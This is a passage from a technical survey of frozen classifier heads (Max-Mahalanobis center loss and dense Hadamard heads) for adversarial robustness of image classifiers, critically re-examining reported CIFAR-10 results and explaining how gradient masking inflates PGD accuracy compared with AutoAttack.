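The perpendicular part cancels, leaving twice the difference between the rival class's score and the correct class's score. This difference also keeps a usable gradient where cross-entropy has none. AutoAttack's second PGD attack uses score differences of this kind, so it tests a distance-trained network better than an attack using either the training loss or cross-entropy.

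## The Max-Mahalanobis center loss

The Max-Mahalanobis center loss (MMC), which Pang, Xu and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2020, trains the encoder to minimise the squared distance between each input's features and the centre for its class in a frozen simplex head. It developed from Max-Mahalanobis linear discriminant analysis (MMLDA), a 2018 method by Pang, Du and Zhu that uses the same head with a cross-entropy loss.

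### The 2018 forerunner

Classical linear discriminant analysis models each class as a Gaussian with its own mean and a spread common to all classes, and assigns a new point to the most probable class. Logistic regression, the two-class version of a softmax head, fits the boundary directly without modelling how the points in each class are distributed. In 1975 Bradley Efron showed that if the data fit this Gaussian model, logistic regression needs more training points than linear discriminant analysis to reach the same error rate. Its disadvantage generally grows with the Mahalanobis distance between the two class means, which is measured in units of the spread.

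Images do not form Gaussian clouds in pixel space, but an encoder might learn to produce features that do. Suppose the features of each class follow a standard normal distribution around the class centre, and two centres lie a distance $\Delta$ apart. Pang, Du and Zhu show that the average distance from a feature to the boundary between the two classes is then

$$\mathbb{E}[d] = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-\Delta^2/8} + \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\big(1 - 2\Phi(-\tfrac{\Delta}{2})\big),$$

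where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ten classes and centres of length 10, $\Delta$ is 14.9 and the formula gives 7.45, which is $\Delta/2$ to many decimal places. This is why they maximise the smallest half-distance between centres, and so arrive at the simplex.

With equally frequent classes, Bayes' theorem turns the Gaussian model into a softmax over distances to the centres. The MMLDA loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, which is cross-entropy on a frozen head when the centres have equal length. With ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, the head raised the clean error rate slightly, from 7.13% to 8.04%. The 2018 paper also reported 91.2% accuracy under an iterative attack for a network trained only on clean images. Pang, Xu and colleagues later measured only 9.7% accuracy for MMLDA under 50-step PGD, even with a slightly smaller perturbation budget.

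### Generating the centres

Both papers build the simplex by the same recursion. The first centre is the first coordinate direction. Each later centre $w_i$ starts as a zero vector, and the recursion fills in its entries from left to right:

$$w_i(j) = -\frac{1}{w_j(j)}\Big(\frac{1}{K-1} + \sum_{m<j} w_i(m)\,w_j(m)\Big) \;\text{ for } j<i, \qquad w_i(i) = \sqrt{1-\sum_{m<i} w_i(m)^2}.$$

Entry $j$ is the only value that makes the new centre's inner product with the earlier centre $w_j$ equal to $-1/(K-1)$, the value for a simplex. The last entry gives the new centre length 1. Once all $K$ centres are complete, the recursion multiplies them by the chosen length $c$.

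With ten classes and $c=10$, the first centre is $(10, 0, 0, \dots)$, the second is $(-1.11, 9.94, 0, \dots)$ and the third is $(-1.11, -1.24, 9.86, 0, \dots)$. The tenth centre reaches full length in its first nine entries, so every coordinate from the tenth onwards is zero for all classes. Xu, Li and Yang criticise this as a waste of feature dimensions.

An encoder that ends in a ReLU produces only non-negative features, which can never be assigned to the tenth class. It therefore could not exceed 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where each class makes up a tenth of the test images. Pang, Xu and colleagues reached 92.7% with MMC after clean training, so their encoder must also produce negative feature values.

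The length $c$ is the only setting. If it is too small, the Gaussian clouds overlap, and if it is too large, the encoder's weights tend to grow sharply during training and the network overfits. Pang, Du and Zhu compared values by five-fold cross-validation on CIFAR-10 and found the lowest error at a squared length of 100, or $c = 10$. The later paper kept this value.

### Why the centres are fixed

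The MMC loss is the squared distance introduced earlier, $L_{\mathrm{MMC}} = \tfrac12\|z - w_y\|^2$. The older center loss has the same formula, but after each batch the trainer moves every centre towards the current features of its class. Features and centres could then shrink to zero together, so users add the center loss to cross-entropy with a weight $\lambda$. Cross-entropy separates the classes, the center loss compacts them, and $\lambda$ balances the two. In MMC, the designer fixes the separation before training by choosing $c$, so the encoder only has to reduce the distance between each feature and its class centre.

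Rigid, equally spaced centres may ask too much of an encoder on a hard dataset. Pang, Xu and colleagues sketch two remedies, without testing either. The first lets each centre $\mu_y$ move but ties it to its preset position $w_y$:

$$L = \tfrac12\|z-\mu_y\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2\alpha}\|\mu_y - w_y\|^2 .$$

Let $m$ be the mean feature of a class. When $\mu_y$ is at its optimal position, the average loss for the class is half the spread of its features around $m$ plus $\|m-w_y\|^2/(2(1+\alpha))$. The variant would therefore weaken the pull on the class mean toward $w_y$ without weakening the pressure to keep the class compact.

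The second proposed remedy, for related classes, is to place the centres recursively. CIFAR-100, for example, groups its 100 classes into 20 superclasses of five, such as different kinds of tree. The recursion would first place 20 widely spaced centres for the superclasses, then arrange five closer ones around each for its classes.

### The density theorems

The case for squared distance over cross-entropy rests on how densely each loss packs the training images in feature space. For a feature whose loss is $C$, Pang, Xu and colleagues take the thin region $\Delta B$ in which the loss lies between $C$ and $C+\Delta C$. They define the sample density as the number of training images in that region divided by its volume:

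$$\mathrm{SD}(z) = \frac{\Delta N}{\mathrm{Vol}(\Delta B)} .$$

Under MMC, the features with loss $C$ form a sphere of radius $\sqrt{2C}$ around the class centre. Let class $k$ have $N_k$ training images, let $p_k$ be the probability density of their losses, and let $d$ be the number of feature dimensions. The theorem for MMC is

$$\mathrm{SD}(z) \;\propto\; \frac{N_k\, p_k(C)}{C^{(d-1)/2}} .$$

The numerator counts the images of the class with a loss near $C$, and the denominator grows with the surface of the sphere they occupy. With 11 feature dimensions, for example, the formula gives images with a loss of 1 a density 32 times that of the same number of images with a loss of 2. The proof makes a small error by treating the region as $\Delta C$ thick, when its thickness is about $\Delta C/\sqrt{2C}$. The exponent should be $(d-2)/2$, which makes little difference when $d$ is large.

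Pang, Xu and colleagues write that the density grows exponentially as the loss goes to zero. In the formula, it grows only as a power of $1/C$, and only if $p_k(C)$ stays constant. If the features are normally distributed around the centre, $p_k(C)$ shrinks along with the volume, and the density levels off at a finite value.

The theorem for cross-entropy covers a broader family of losses, with scores of the form $s_k = -\sigma_k\|z-w_k\|^2 + b_k$, where $\sigma_k$ is a scale for each class and $b_k$ a constant. It keeps only the strongest rival $j$ of the correct class $k$. The features with loss $C$ then lie approximately on a sphere again, and

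$$\mathrm{SD}(z) \;\propto\; \frac{N_{kj}\,p_{kj}(C)}{\Big[A_{kj} + \dfrac{\log(e^{C}-1)}{\sigma_k-\sigma_j}\Big]^{(d-1)/2}}, \qquad A_{kj} = \frac{\sigma_k\sigma_j\|w_k-w_j\|^2}{(\sigma_k-\sigma_j)^2} + \frac{b_k-b_j}{\sigma_k-\sigma_j} .$$

Here $N_{kj}$ is the number of images of class $k$ whose strongest rival is $j$, $p_{kj}$ is the density of their losses, and the bracket is the squared radius of the sphere. If $\sigma_k$ is smaller than $\sigma_j$, the radius grows without limit as the loss approaches zero, so training pushes features ever further out and they become sparse. If $\sigma_k$ is larger, the loss cannot fall below a certain positive value.

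The formula applies only when $\sigma_k$ and $\sigma_j$ differ. They are equal in an ordinary softmax head and in MMLDA, so the theorem covers neither. When they are equal, the sphere becomes a plane, and the paper makes the weaker claim that cross-entropy lets features lie anywhere between two parallel planes.

That claim is correct, and a calculation shows how small a margin is enough for a low cross-entropy loss. With one dominant rival class, the loss falls to 0.01 when the correct class's score leads by 4.6. With ten simplex centres of length 10, a feature reaches this lead only 0.31 units past the decision boundary, while the class centre is 7.45 units past it.

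The paper also points out that $N_{kj}$ is much smaller than $N_k$. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images but a million combinations of class and rival, so on average fewer than two images fall into each. Part of this contrast arises because the theorem divides the number of images with rival $j$ by the volume around the whole sphere, although other classes may be the strongest rival over much of it.

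### From density to robustness

Schmidt and colleagues (2018) showed that learning a robust classifier can take far more training data than learning an ordinary one. By analogy, Pang, Xu and colleagues reason that densely packed features will give each image enough neighbours for robust learning. But Schmidt and colleagues' result is about the number of images, which doesn't increase when features move closer together.

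Density also depends on the scale of feature space. Halving all features and centres multiplies the density by $2^d$ without changing any prediction on clean or perturbed images. One could measure density relative to the spacing of the centres, but this leads back to the half-distance guarantee, which requires the features of *perturbed* images to stay near the centre. The density theorems describe the unperturbed training images.

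One experiment in the paper comes close to testing density alone. It replaces the simplex with centres drawn at random from a sphere of the same radius. The loss still packs the features together, but the centres are no longer optimally spaced. After clean training, accuracy under 50-step PGD was 18.4% with random centres, 24.8% with the simplex and 3.6% with cross-entropy. The authors conclude that density by itself improves robustness.

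*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) undermined this conclusion with a better attack, which reduced the accuracy of MMC trained on clean images to below 0.5% at almost the same budget. Packing clean features densely therefore does not protect them, and any robustness of an MMC network has to come from adversarial training. The 2020 paper also calls the MMC paper's theory mostly unrelated to the defence.

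### Results with adversarial training

Pang, Xu and colleagues give two reasons why squared distance should suit adversarial training. One is that its gradient grows with the distance. Perturbed images behave like outliers, and squared distance gives outliers more weight, whereas the plain distance would pull equally hard on every image. The other is the inequality

$$\|z-w_y\|^2 + \|z'-w_y\|^2 \;\ge\; \tfrac12\|z-z'\|^2 ,$$

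where $z$ and $z'$ are the features of the clean and the perturbed image. Training both towards the same centre also limits the distance between them, which other methods achieve with a separate matching term. Standard adversarial training uses only the perturbed image, but the limit survives if the attack maximises the distance, because the clean feature is then at least as close to the centre.

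The experiment used ResNet-32 networks trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data, with ten-step PGD at a budget of 8/255. One pair was trained against untargeted attacks, which push the image towards any wrong class, and another against targeted attacks, which push it towards one chosen wrong class. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with 50-step PGD as the test attack.

| Training attack | Loss | Clean | Targeted, 8/255 | Untargeted, 8/255 | Targeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 16/255 |
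|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Cross-entropy | 80.9 | 69.4 | 53.9 | 38.5 | 21.5 |
| Untargeted | MMC | 81.8 | 70.1 | 55.0 | 39.9 | 27.7 |
| Targeted | Cross-entropy | 83.7 | 69.8 | 47.8 | 31.2 | 16.0 |
| Targeted | MMC | 83.0 | 67.0 | 53.5 | 44.7 | 45.1 |

With untargeted training, MMC gains 0.9 points of clean accuracy and 1.1 points under the untargeted attack at the training budget. These gains could be due to chance, because each accuracy has a sampling error of about half a point with 10,000 test images, and a second training run could shift it further.

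With targeted training, the differences are larger in both directions. At 8/255, MMC is 5.7 points better under the untargeted attack and 2.8 points worse under the targeted one. At 16/255, it is 29.1 points better under the untargeted attack.

That last figure looks too good. Doubling the budget lowers the cross-entropy network's accuracy by 31.8 points but the MMC network's by only 8.4. At 16/255, the MMC network's accuracy is also slightly lower under the targeted attack than under the untargeted one (44.7% against 45.1%). Any image that a targeted attack turns into the wrong class also counts as an untargeted success, so the untargeted attack must have missed perturbations that work.

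The likely reason is that the untargeted PGD attack on MMC networks maximised the squared distance from the correct centre, so it can use its perturbation budget on feature changes that affect no score. The paper's appendix also defines a better objective, the distance to the nearest incorrect centre minus the distance to the correct one, in which those harmless changes cancel. The paper uses this objective only in the C&W attack, which searches for the smallest Euclidean perturbation that changes the prediction. MMC networks still required larger perturbations on average than cross-entropy networks under that attack, 0.73 against 0.68 after untargeted training and 0.85 against 0.63 after targeted training.

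Even if we accept the table's results, they cannot show that freezing the head helped, because the MMC networks differ from the cross-entropy networks in both the loss and the head, which is frozen rather than learned. An adversarially trained MMLDA network, which uses cross-entropy with a frozen head, would separate the two effects, but the paper includes MMLDA only with clean training.

### The released model under AutoAttack

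Croce and Hein (2020) independently tested an adversarially trained MMC network released by its authors. They list it in *AutoAttack*, the public code for their attacks, with 80.89% clean accuracy and a reported robust accuracy of 55.0%, which falls to 43.48% under AutoAttack. The clean accuracy differs from the 81.8% in the table above, so this may be a different training run.

RobustBench lists each model's AutoAttack result alongside the best known result of any attack on it. In a 2024 copy of its CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the MMC network ranks 77th of 95 entries, and both results are 43.48%. The copy appears in *Initial Query*, a test question for language models on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website.

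This network's measured accuracy varies widely between attacks. AutoAttack's version of PGD leaves 57.07% accuracy with a cross-entropy loss and 43.50% with a loss based on score differences. The choice of loss explains almost all of this gap, since plain PGD with fixed steps leaves 56.0% with cross-entropy and 44.4% when it attacks the difference between the correct score and the highest rival score.

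Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduces accuracy to 49.73%. That is lower than under PGD on cross-entropy, even though PGD has full access to the network, which is a typical sign of gradient masking. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, PGD on cross-entropy is the stronger attack, as is normal, with 44.75% accuracy compared to 53.10% under Square Attack.

AutoAttack lowers the reported accuracy by 11.5 points, about ten times MMC's 1.1-point advantage over cross-entropy. Croce and Hein's list contains no cross-entropy ResNet-32 trained by the same recipe, so the difference between the two losses under AutoAttack can only be estimated. Networks trained with ordinary adversarial training are usually 3 to 5 points less accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD. If that held for the cross-entropy network in the table, its accuracy would be 49% to 51%, which is 5 to 7 points higher than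 the MMC network's.

The MMC model also has no visible advantage over other networks. Wang and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained with ordinary adversarial training, reached 82.92% clean accuracy and 46.74% under AutoAttack, though it has many times more weights than ResNet-32. The large lead at 16/255 was measured with the same distance-maximising attack that overstated the accuracy at 8/255, so it is not reliable evidence for MMC either.

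## A dense orthogonal head with a weighted clean and adversarial loss

Xu, Li and Yang kept MMC's squared distance and frozen head, but replaced the simplex head with an orthogonal one that has no zero entries and gave clean images their own term in the loss. On CIFAR-10, their best networks score about a point higher than ordinary adversarial training, both on clean images and under AutoAttack. It is hard to tell from their experiments whether the frozen head contributed to this gain.

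### Structural redundancy

With one MMC centre per column, the weight matrix $W_0$ is upper triangular, and every row after the $K$-th contains only zeros. Xu, Li and Yang show that for a purely linear encoder $f(x) = Vx$ with $P$ features, where the scores are $W_0Vx$, these zeros cancel all but the first $K$ rows of $V$. The other $P-K$ features therefore never affect a score. They call this structural redundancy and argue that it can make the network underfit. With ten classes, it affects 54 of the 64 features in ResNet-32 (55 counting the tenth coordinate, which is also zero).

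They tested this on MNIST images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. They trained a linear network with one hidden layer on the first 2,000 images for ten passes, and repeated this five times for each of several values of $P$. As $P$ grew, accuracy stayed flat with MMC's head but rose with the dense head on both training and test images.

A truly linear encoder cannot explain that rise. Let $b_k(x)$ be the output for class $k$ of an ordinary linear regression that predicts 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The linear encoder with the lowest squared distance then outputs $\sum_k b_k(x)\,w_k$, and the score of class $j$ is

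$$c^2\, b_j \;\text{ (orthogonal)}, \qquad \frac{c^2}{K-1}\Big(K b_j - \sum_k b_k\Big) \;\text{ (simplex)}.$$

Both networks predict the class with the largest $b_j$ whatever the value of $P$, so they would make identical predictions if fully trained. The gap must come from incomplete training or from something non-linear in the network, most plausibly an activation function between the hidden layer and the head. An activation function acts on each feature separately, so a head that uses all $P$ features can combine more non-linear functions of the input than a head that uses nine.

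The objection could therefore apply to a ResNet, whose last activation comes just before the averaging and the head. But the layers before that activation can compensate. Another remedy besides the dense head is a random rotation of the simplex head, which would also remove the zeros and would keep the centres as far apart as possible.

Xu and Yang warned in an earlier paper that presetting the weights may limit learning when there are more features than classes. They instead trained the head and penalised departures from the simplex.

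### Building the matrix

The dense head requires the number of features to be a power of two, $P = 2^T$. For class vectors of length $c$, the construction starts from the single number $H_1 = c/\sqrt{P}$. Four copies of the current $n \times n$ matrix $H_n$, one of them with its signs reversed, form the next matrix, and $T$ such doublings give the full one:

$$H_{2n} = \begin{pmatrix} H_n & -H_n \\ H_n & H_n \end{pmatrix}.$$

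The first $K$ columns of the final matrix are the class vectors. With four features, three classes and length 10, the starting number is 5, and two doublings give

$$H_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 5 & -5 \\ 5 & 5 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad
H_4 = \begin{bmatrix} 5 & -5 & -5 & 5 \\ 5 & 5 & -5 & -5 \\ 5 & -5 & 5 & -5 \\ 5 & 5 & 5 & 5 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The class vectors are $w_1 = (5,5,5,5)$, $w_2 = (-5,5,-5,5)$ and $w_3 = (-5,-5,5,5)$. Each has length 10, and every pair has an inner product of zero. In ResNet-32 the entries are all 1.25 or −1.25.

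Apart from its scale, this is a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix of ones and minus ones with orthogonal columns. Hoffer and colleagues had already proposed a truncated Hadamard matrix as a fixed head in 2018. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations* (2026) uses columns of such a matrix as target codes in object detection and image segmentation, where the redundancy in the codes helps detect attacks.

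Orthogonal centres are closer together than simplex centres of the same length. In the example, the squared distance between any two is 200 rather than 300, so the centres are 18% closer. The difference shrinks to 5% for ten classes and 0.5% for a hundred. Orthogonality also limits the number of classes to the number of features, so ResNet-32 would need a wider last layer for CIFAR-100. All the paper's experiments use ten-class datasets, and the authors concede that orthogonal centres may be a poor assumption for thousands of closely related classes.

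Every class vector except the first has negative values in half its entries. An encoder that ends in a ReLU could get no closer to those centres than a squared distance of 50, which is the square of half the distance between two centres. Xu, Li and Yang therefore use PReLU, which multiplies negative values by a learned factor instead of setting them to zero.

### The loss

The encoder minimises a weighted average of two squared distances:

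$$\frac1P\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha\,\|f(x)-w_y\|^2 + (1-\alpha)\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-w_y\|^2\Big].$$

Ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255 approximates the maximum. The factor $1/P$ only keeps the size of the loss similar across networks.

The second term is the min-max objective of ordinary adversarial training, except that it uses squared distance instead of cross-entropy and the head is frozen. At $\alpha = 0$ only this term remains, and the method is adversarially trained MMC with different centres. At $\alpha = 1$ the network trains only on clean images.

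The resemblance to TRADES appears once the loss is written in terms of the clean feature $z$ and the perturbed feature $z'$. Expanding the second square gives

$$\|z-w_y\|^2 + (1-\alpha)\Big[\|z'-z\|^2 + 2\,(z'-z)\cdot(z-w_y)\Big].$$

The term before the bracket is a classification loss on the clean image, as in TRADES. Inside the bracket, $\|z'-z\|^2$ penalises the change in the feature caused by the attack. The divergence in TRADES similarly penalises the change in the output probabilities. The inner product has no counterpart in TRADES. It is positive when the perturbation moves the feature further from its class centre and negative when it moves it closer. It is zero when the clean feature is exactly at its centre, and the loss then becomes a version of TRADES on features with weight $\beta = 1-\alpha$.

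The two losses differ when they are weighted heavily towards robustness. When $\beta$ is very large, the matching term dominates the TRADES loss, and a network can minimise that term by giving every image the same output. As $\alpha$ falls to zero, the loss of Xu, Li and Yang becomes the adversarial training loss, which still requires the network to predict the right class.

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, prove a general relation between the two kinds of objective. Suppose both use the same distance, one that obeys the triangle inequality, in place of cross-entropy and KL divergence. Write $R_{\mathrm{AT}}$ for the adversarial training objective and $R_{\mathrm{TRADES}}$ for the TRADES objective. Then for every network and every $\beta \ge 1$,

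$$R_{\mathrm{AT}} \;\le\; R_{\mathrm{TRADES}} \;\le\; (1+2\beta)\,R_{\mathrm{AT}} .$$

Squared distance violates the triangle inequality, but the same argument works with looser constants, ½ on the left and $1+4\beta$ on the right. A network that brings one objective to zero therefore brings the other to zero. At realistic losses, the bounds relate the two objectives only loosely. With $\beta = 6$, even the original bounds are a factor of 13 apart, so the two objectives can easily have different minimizers.

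### What the weight trades

Xu, Li and Yang trained ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 with seven values of $\alpha$ and class vectors of length 10. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column uses a Euclidean budget of 0.5, which the networks were not trained against.

| $\alpha$ | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, Euclidean 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 78.48 | 43.89 | 52.56 |
| 0.05 | 78.43 | 44.41 | 52.52 |
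| 0.15 | 80.43 | 44.15 | 53.48 |
| 0.2 | 81.21 | 43.64 | 53.54 |
| 0.3 | 81.70 | 41.42 | 52.27 |
| 0.4 | 80.74 | 39.37 | 52.21 |
| 0.5 | 81.84 | 36.43 | 51.52 |

Raising the weight on clean images, $\alpha$, from 0.05 to 0.15 adds 2 points of clean accuracy and lowers AutoAttack accuracy by 0.26 points, less than the sampling error of about half a point. From 0.15 to 0.3, clean accuracy rises by 1.3 points and robust accuracy falls by 2.7. From 0.3 to 0.5, robust accuracy falls by another 5 points and clean accuracy hardly changes. The authors describe performance as stable for $\alpha$ between roughly 0.1 and 0.4, but robust accuracy drops by nearly 5 points between 0.15 and 0.4.

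Even when the clean and adversarial losses have equal weight, clean accuracy stays more than 10 points below the 92.62% that the same network reaches when trained only on clean images. One likely reason is that squared distance pulls harder on outlying features, so the perturbed images dominate the update.

The length of the class vectors matters less. For lengths from 7 to 13, with $\alpha$ at 0.15, clean accuracy stays between 80.1% and 80.6%. Accuracy under AutoAttack stays between 43.5% and 44.2%, except at length 12, where it is 40.06%. That figure is either a misprint or a sign that single training runs can differ by several points, which would be more than the method's advantage over ordinary adversarial training.

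### Against ordinary adversarial training and TRADES

The baselines were trained for the paper on CIFAR-10, using the default settings from each baseline's original paper. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) is adversarial training with an extra penalty on the difference between the scores for the clean and perturbed images.

| Method | Clean | PGD-20, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | PGD-20, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
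|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 79.42 | 48.44 | 42.99 | 19.28 | 10.92 |
| ALP | 80.70 | 48.27 | 43.23 | 19.70 | 12.27 |
| TRADES, $\beta = 1$ | 82.22 | 39.93 | 34.62 | 10.70 | 6.15 |
| TRADES, $\beta = 6$ | 74.04 | 45.90 | 40.78 | 21.06 | 14.49 |
| Dense head, $\alpha = 0.15$ | 80.43 | 48.83 | 44.15 | 27.50 | 12.31 |

The dense head beats adversarial training by 1.0 points in clean accuracy and by 1.2 points under AutoAttack at the training budget. ALP comes closer to the dense head, with slightly higher clean accuracy but 0.9 points lower robust accuracy. At twice the training budget (16/255), the dense head leads adversarial training by 8.2 points under PGD but by only 1.4 under AutoAttack. As with MMC, PGD at this budget greatly overstates the robustness of distance-trained networks.

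The margin over TRADES is wider. An $\alpha$ of 0.3 gives 0.5 points less clean accuracy than TRADES with $\beta = 1$ but 6.8 points more under AutoAttack. An $\alpha$ of 0.05 beats TRADES with $\beta = 6$ by 4.4 points on clean images and 3.6 under attack. But TRADES does unusually badly here. It is less robust than ordinary adversarial training at both settings, whereas it was more robust in Wang and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-18. The much smaller ResNet-32 may not have the capacity to both fit the clean images and keep its outputs steady. Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 also beats every network in the $\alpha$ sweep on clean images and under AutoAttack.

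Results on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, are similar. With $\alpha$ at 0.3 and a budget of 0.3 on a 0–1 scale, the dense head reaches 78.80% clean accuracy and 48.35% under AutoAttack, compared with 77.76% and 45.99% for adversarial training. TRADES with $\beta = 1$ has higher clean accuracy, 86.06%, but only 29.61% under AutoAttack.

The comparison with MMC gives some evidence that structural redundancy does little harm to accuracy. Both methods use ResNet-32, and with $\alpha$ at 0.2 the dense head beats the released MMC network by only 0.3 points on clean images and 0.2 under AutoAttack. If more than fifty idle features were holding MMC back, using them should have brought a larger gain. The test is imperfect because Xu, Li and Yang took MMC's figures from RobustBench instead of retraining it, so the loss weights and training details also differ.

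### Head or loss?

The dense-head network differs from the adversarial training baseline in its head, its squared loss, its separate clean term and its PReLU activations. Xu, Li and Yang also tuned $\alpha$ in steps of 0.05, while the baselines kept their default settings. They don't report results for a network with the same loss and a trainable head, or for one with cross-entropy on the frozen dense head. Either would have shown how much of the one-point gain comes from freezing.

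Other experiments isolate the effect of the squared loss better. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (Liu, 2023) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and replaced cross-entropy with the squared difference between the ten scores and a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* also used a squared loss, but with the corners of a simplex as targets, and changed the training attack to one that maximises the angle between output and target. The last layer of the ResNet remained trainable in both. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

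| Experiment | Cross-entropy | Squared loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, best checkpoint | 47.88 | 48.43 | 0.55 |
| Liu, final checkpoint | 41.07 | 44.73 | 3.66 |
| *Understanding Square Loss*, 7 PGD steps in training | 41.88 | 44.76 | 2.88 |
| *Understanding Square Loss*, 3 PGD steps in training | 37.08 | 40.46 | 3.38 |

The gain did not lower clean accuracy in the seven-step experiment, where the two losses reached 84.50% and 84.52%. Most of the gain seems to come from reduced robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls late in training while the training loss still improves. Choosing the best checkpoint avoids most of that problem for cross-entropy too, and the squared loss's advantage then shrinks to half a point.

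The fixed targets in these two experiments could also be called a frozen head, attached after the usual last layer. Xu, Li and Yang add the constraint that the features themselves must match the centres, with no trainable linear layer between them. Since a squared loss brings gains of half a point to nearly four points without that constraint, the squared loss could account for the dense head's whole 1.2-point gain.

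Repeated runs would at least show whether the 1.2 points are real. The code is public, and the journal version appeared in *Information Sciences* in April 2022, but no independent replication seems to have been published.

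## Frozen heads trained only on clean images

Pang et al. and Xu et al. also made a bolder claim, that well-spaced frozen heads make a network robust even when it is trained only on clean images. This would avoid most of the computation that robust training requires. Both groups' networks kept more than 92% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and did far better under PGD than normally trained networks, but stronger attacks then reduced their accuracy to almost zero.

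### The evidence offered

Pang and colleagues trained ResNet-32 on clean CIFAR-10 images with the MMC loss, which pulls features towards preset simplex centres. Under 50-step PGD at 8/255, its accuracy was 24.8%, compared with 3.6% for a network trained with a learned head and cross-entropy. The older center loss, whose centres move during training, reached 4.3%. With the deeper ResNet-110, accuracy rose to 31.4% for MMC but did not improve for cross-entropy.

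The ResNet-32 networks were also tested on randomly corrupted images. With Gaussian noise added (standard deviation 0.05 on a 0–1 scale), the MMC network classified 69.3% of images correctly and the cross-entropy network 52.0%. With random rotations of up to 30 degrees, the figures were 87.2% and 83.5%. Gradient masking cannot inflate these results, because the tests use no gradients. But random noise rarely points in the most harmful direction, which is the one an attacker looks for.

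Xu and colleagues reported a much larger effect for their dense orthogonal head. The table shows percentage accuracy for ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. DeepFool is an attack that repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear and steps towards the nearest decision boundary.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | DeepFool | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, learned head | 93.27 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
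| Clean images, frozen orthogonal head | 92.62 | 78.68 | 32.22 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial training, learned head | 79.42 | 48.44 | 48.70 | 42.99 |

AutoAttack fools the network with the frozen head on every test image, even though the network's accuracy under PGD is 30 points higher than with adversarial training. Its clean accuracy is also 13 points higher, and it trains in minutes instead of hours. The gap between attacks is just as wide for perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5, where accuracy is 89.61% under PGD and 0.92% under the C&W attack.

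Xu and colleagues report the zeros in their tables but still suggest the clean-trained network as a "temporary" defence where clean accuracy or training cost matters most, arguing that it resists most typical attacks. But an attacker can choose which attack to run, and AutoAttack's code is public.

Croce and Hein found the same pattern in an MMC network trained only on clean images. Its clean accuracy of 93.52% and reported robust accuracy of 31.4% match those of the ResNet-110 of Pang and colleagues.

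| Attack at 8/255 | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack's PGD, cross-entropy loss | 89.48% |
| Square Attack, no gradients | 35.82% |
| AutoAttack's PGD, score-difference ratio | 0.00% |
| FAB | 0.00% |

The cross-entropy attack fails on almost every image that the network classifies correctly, although an adversarial perturbation within the budget exists for each of them. This 89-point gap is the worst failure of any of AutoAttack's four components on the 49 models that Croce and Hein tested.

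### How the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

A short calculation shows why cross-entropy attacks struggle with these heads. Take an orthogonal head with ten weight vectors of length 10, and an image whose feature vector has reached its class centre. The correct class scores $10 \times 10 = 100$ and each of the nine rivals scores 0. Softmax then gives

$$p_y = \frac{1}{1 + 9e^{-100}}, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{-100}}{1+9e^{-100}} \approx 4\times 10^{-44} \quad (k \ne y).$$

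Neural networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, whose spacing just below 1 is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, so $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's score is $p_y - 1$, which is now exactly zero, so the attack gets no signal to lower that score.

The coefficients of the wrong classes are barely large enough for 32-bit floating point, whose smallest positive number is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, only some 27 times smaller than $p_k$. On the way back to the image, the averaging layer of ResNet-32 divides the gradient by 64, and the layers before it multiply the gradient by weights that are mostly well below 1, so most of what is left rounds to zero. In a simplex head with the same vector length, the correct class's logit is 111 higher than the others, and $e^{-111}$ is too small for the format, so every coefficient is zero from the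 start.

PGD keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so a very small gradient works as well as a large one. But if the gradient is exactly zero, PGD has no direction to follow and the image stays at its starting point. Images whose features lie further from their centres still produce usable gradients, which may be why PGD fools the orthogonal network on some images.

This probably explains the 78.68%, but it is not proven. Xu and colleagues do not state which loss they used, but they used Foolbox's PGD, which maximises cross-entropy by default. Two other results support this explanation. C&W, which works with score differences, succeeds where PGD fails, and a cross-entropy attack leaves the similar MMC network at 89.48%.

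Dividing all the scores by 100 would give the correct class a score of 1 and a probability of about 0.23. The predictions would stay the same, but the gradient would no longer vanish. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) multiplied a model's scores by factors from 0.001 to 1,000 and measured its accuracy under PGD. The accuracy changed markedly with the factor, even though the classifier's decisions were identical.

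A scale-invariant loss, such as AutoAttack's ratio of score differences, does not change when all scores are multiplied by the same positive factor. In the orthogonal example, the ratio's denominator is 100, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the strongest rival's score is 0.01, compared with $4 \times 10^{-44}$ for cross-entropy. If all scores were ten times larger, this derivative would fall to 0.001, but each score would respond ten times as strongly to a change in the pixels, so the gradient with respect to the image would be the same.

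FAB avoids the problem differently, by using the gradients of score differences directly. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced FAB, proves that multiplying all scores by a positive constant or adding a constant to them does not change the perturbation it returns.

### Why the distance attack failed too

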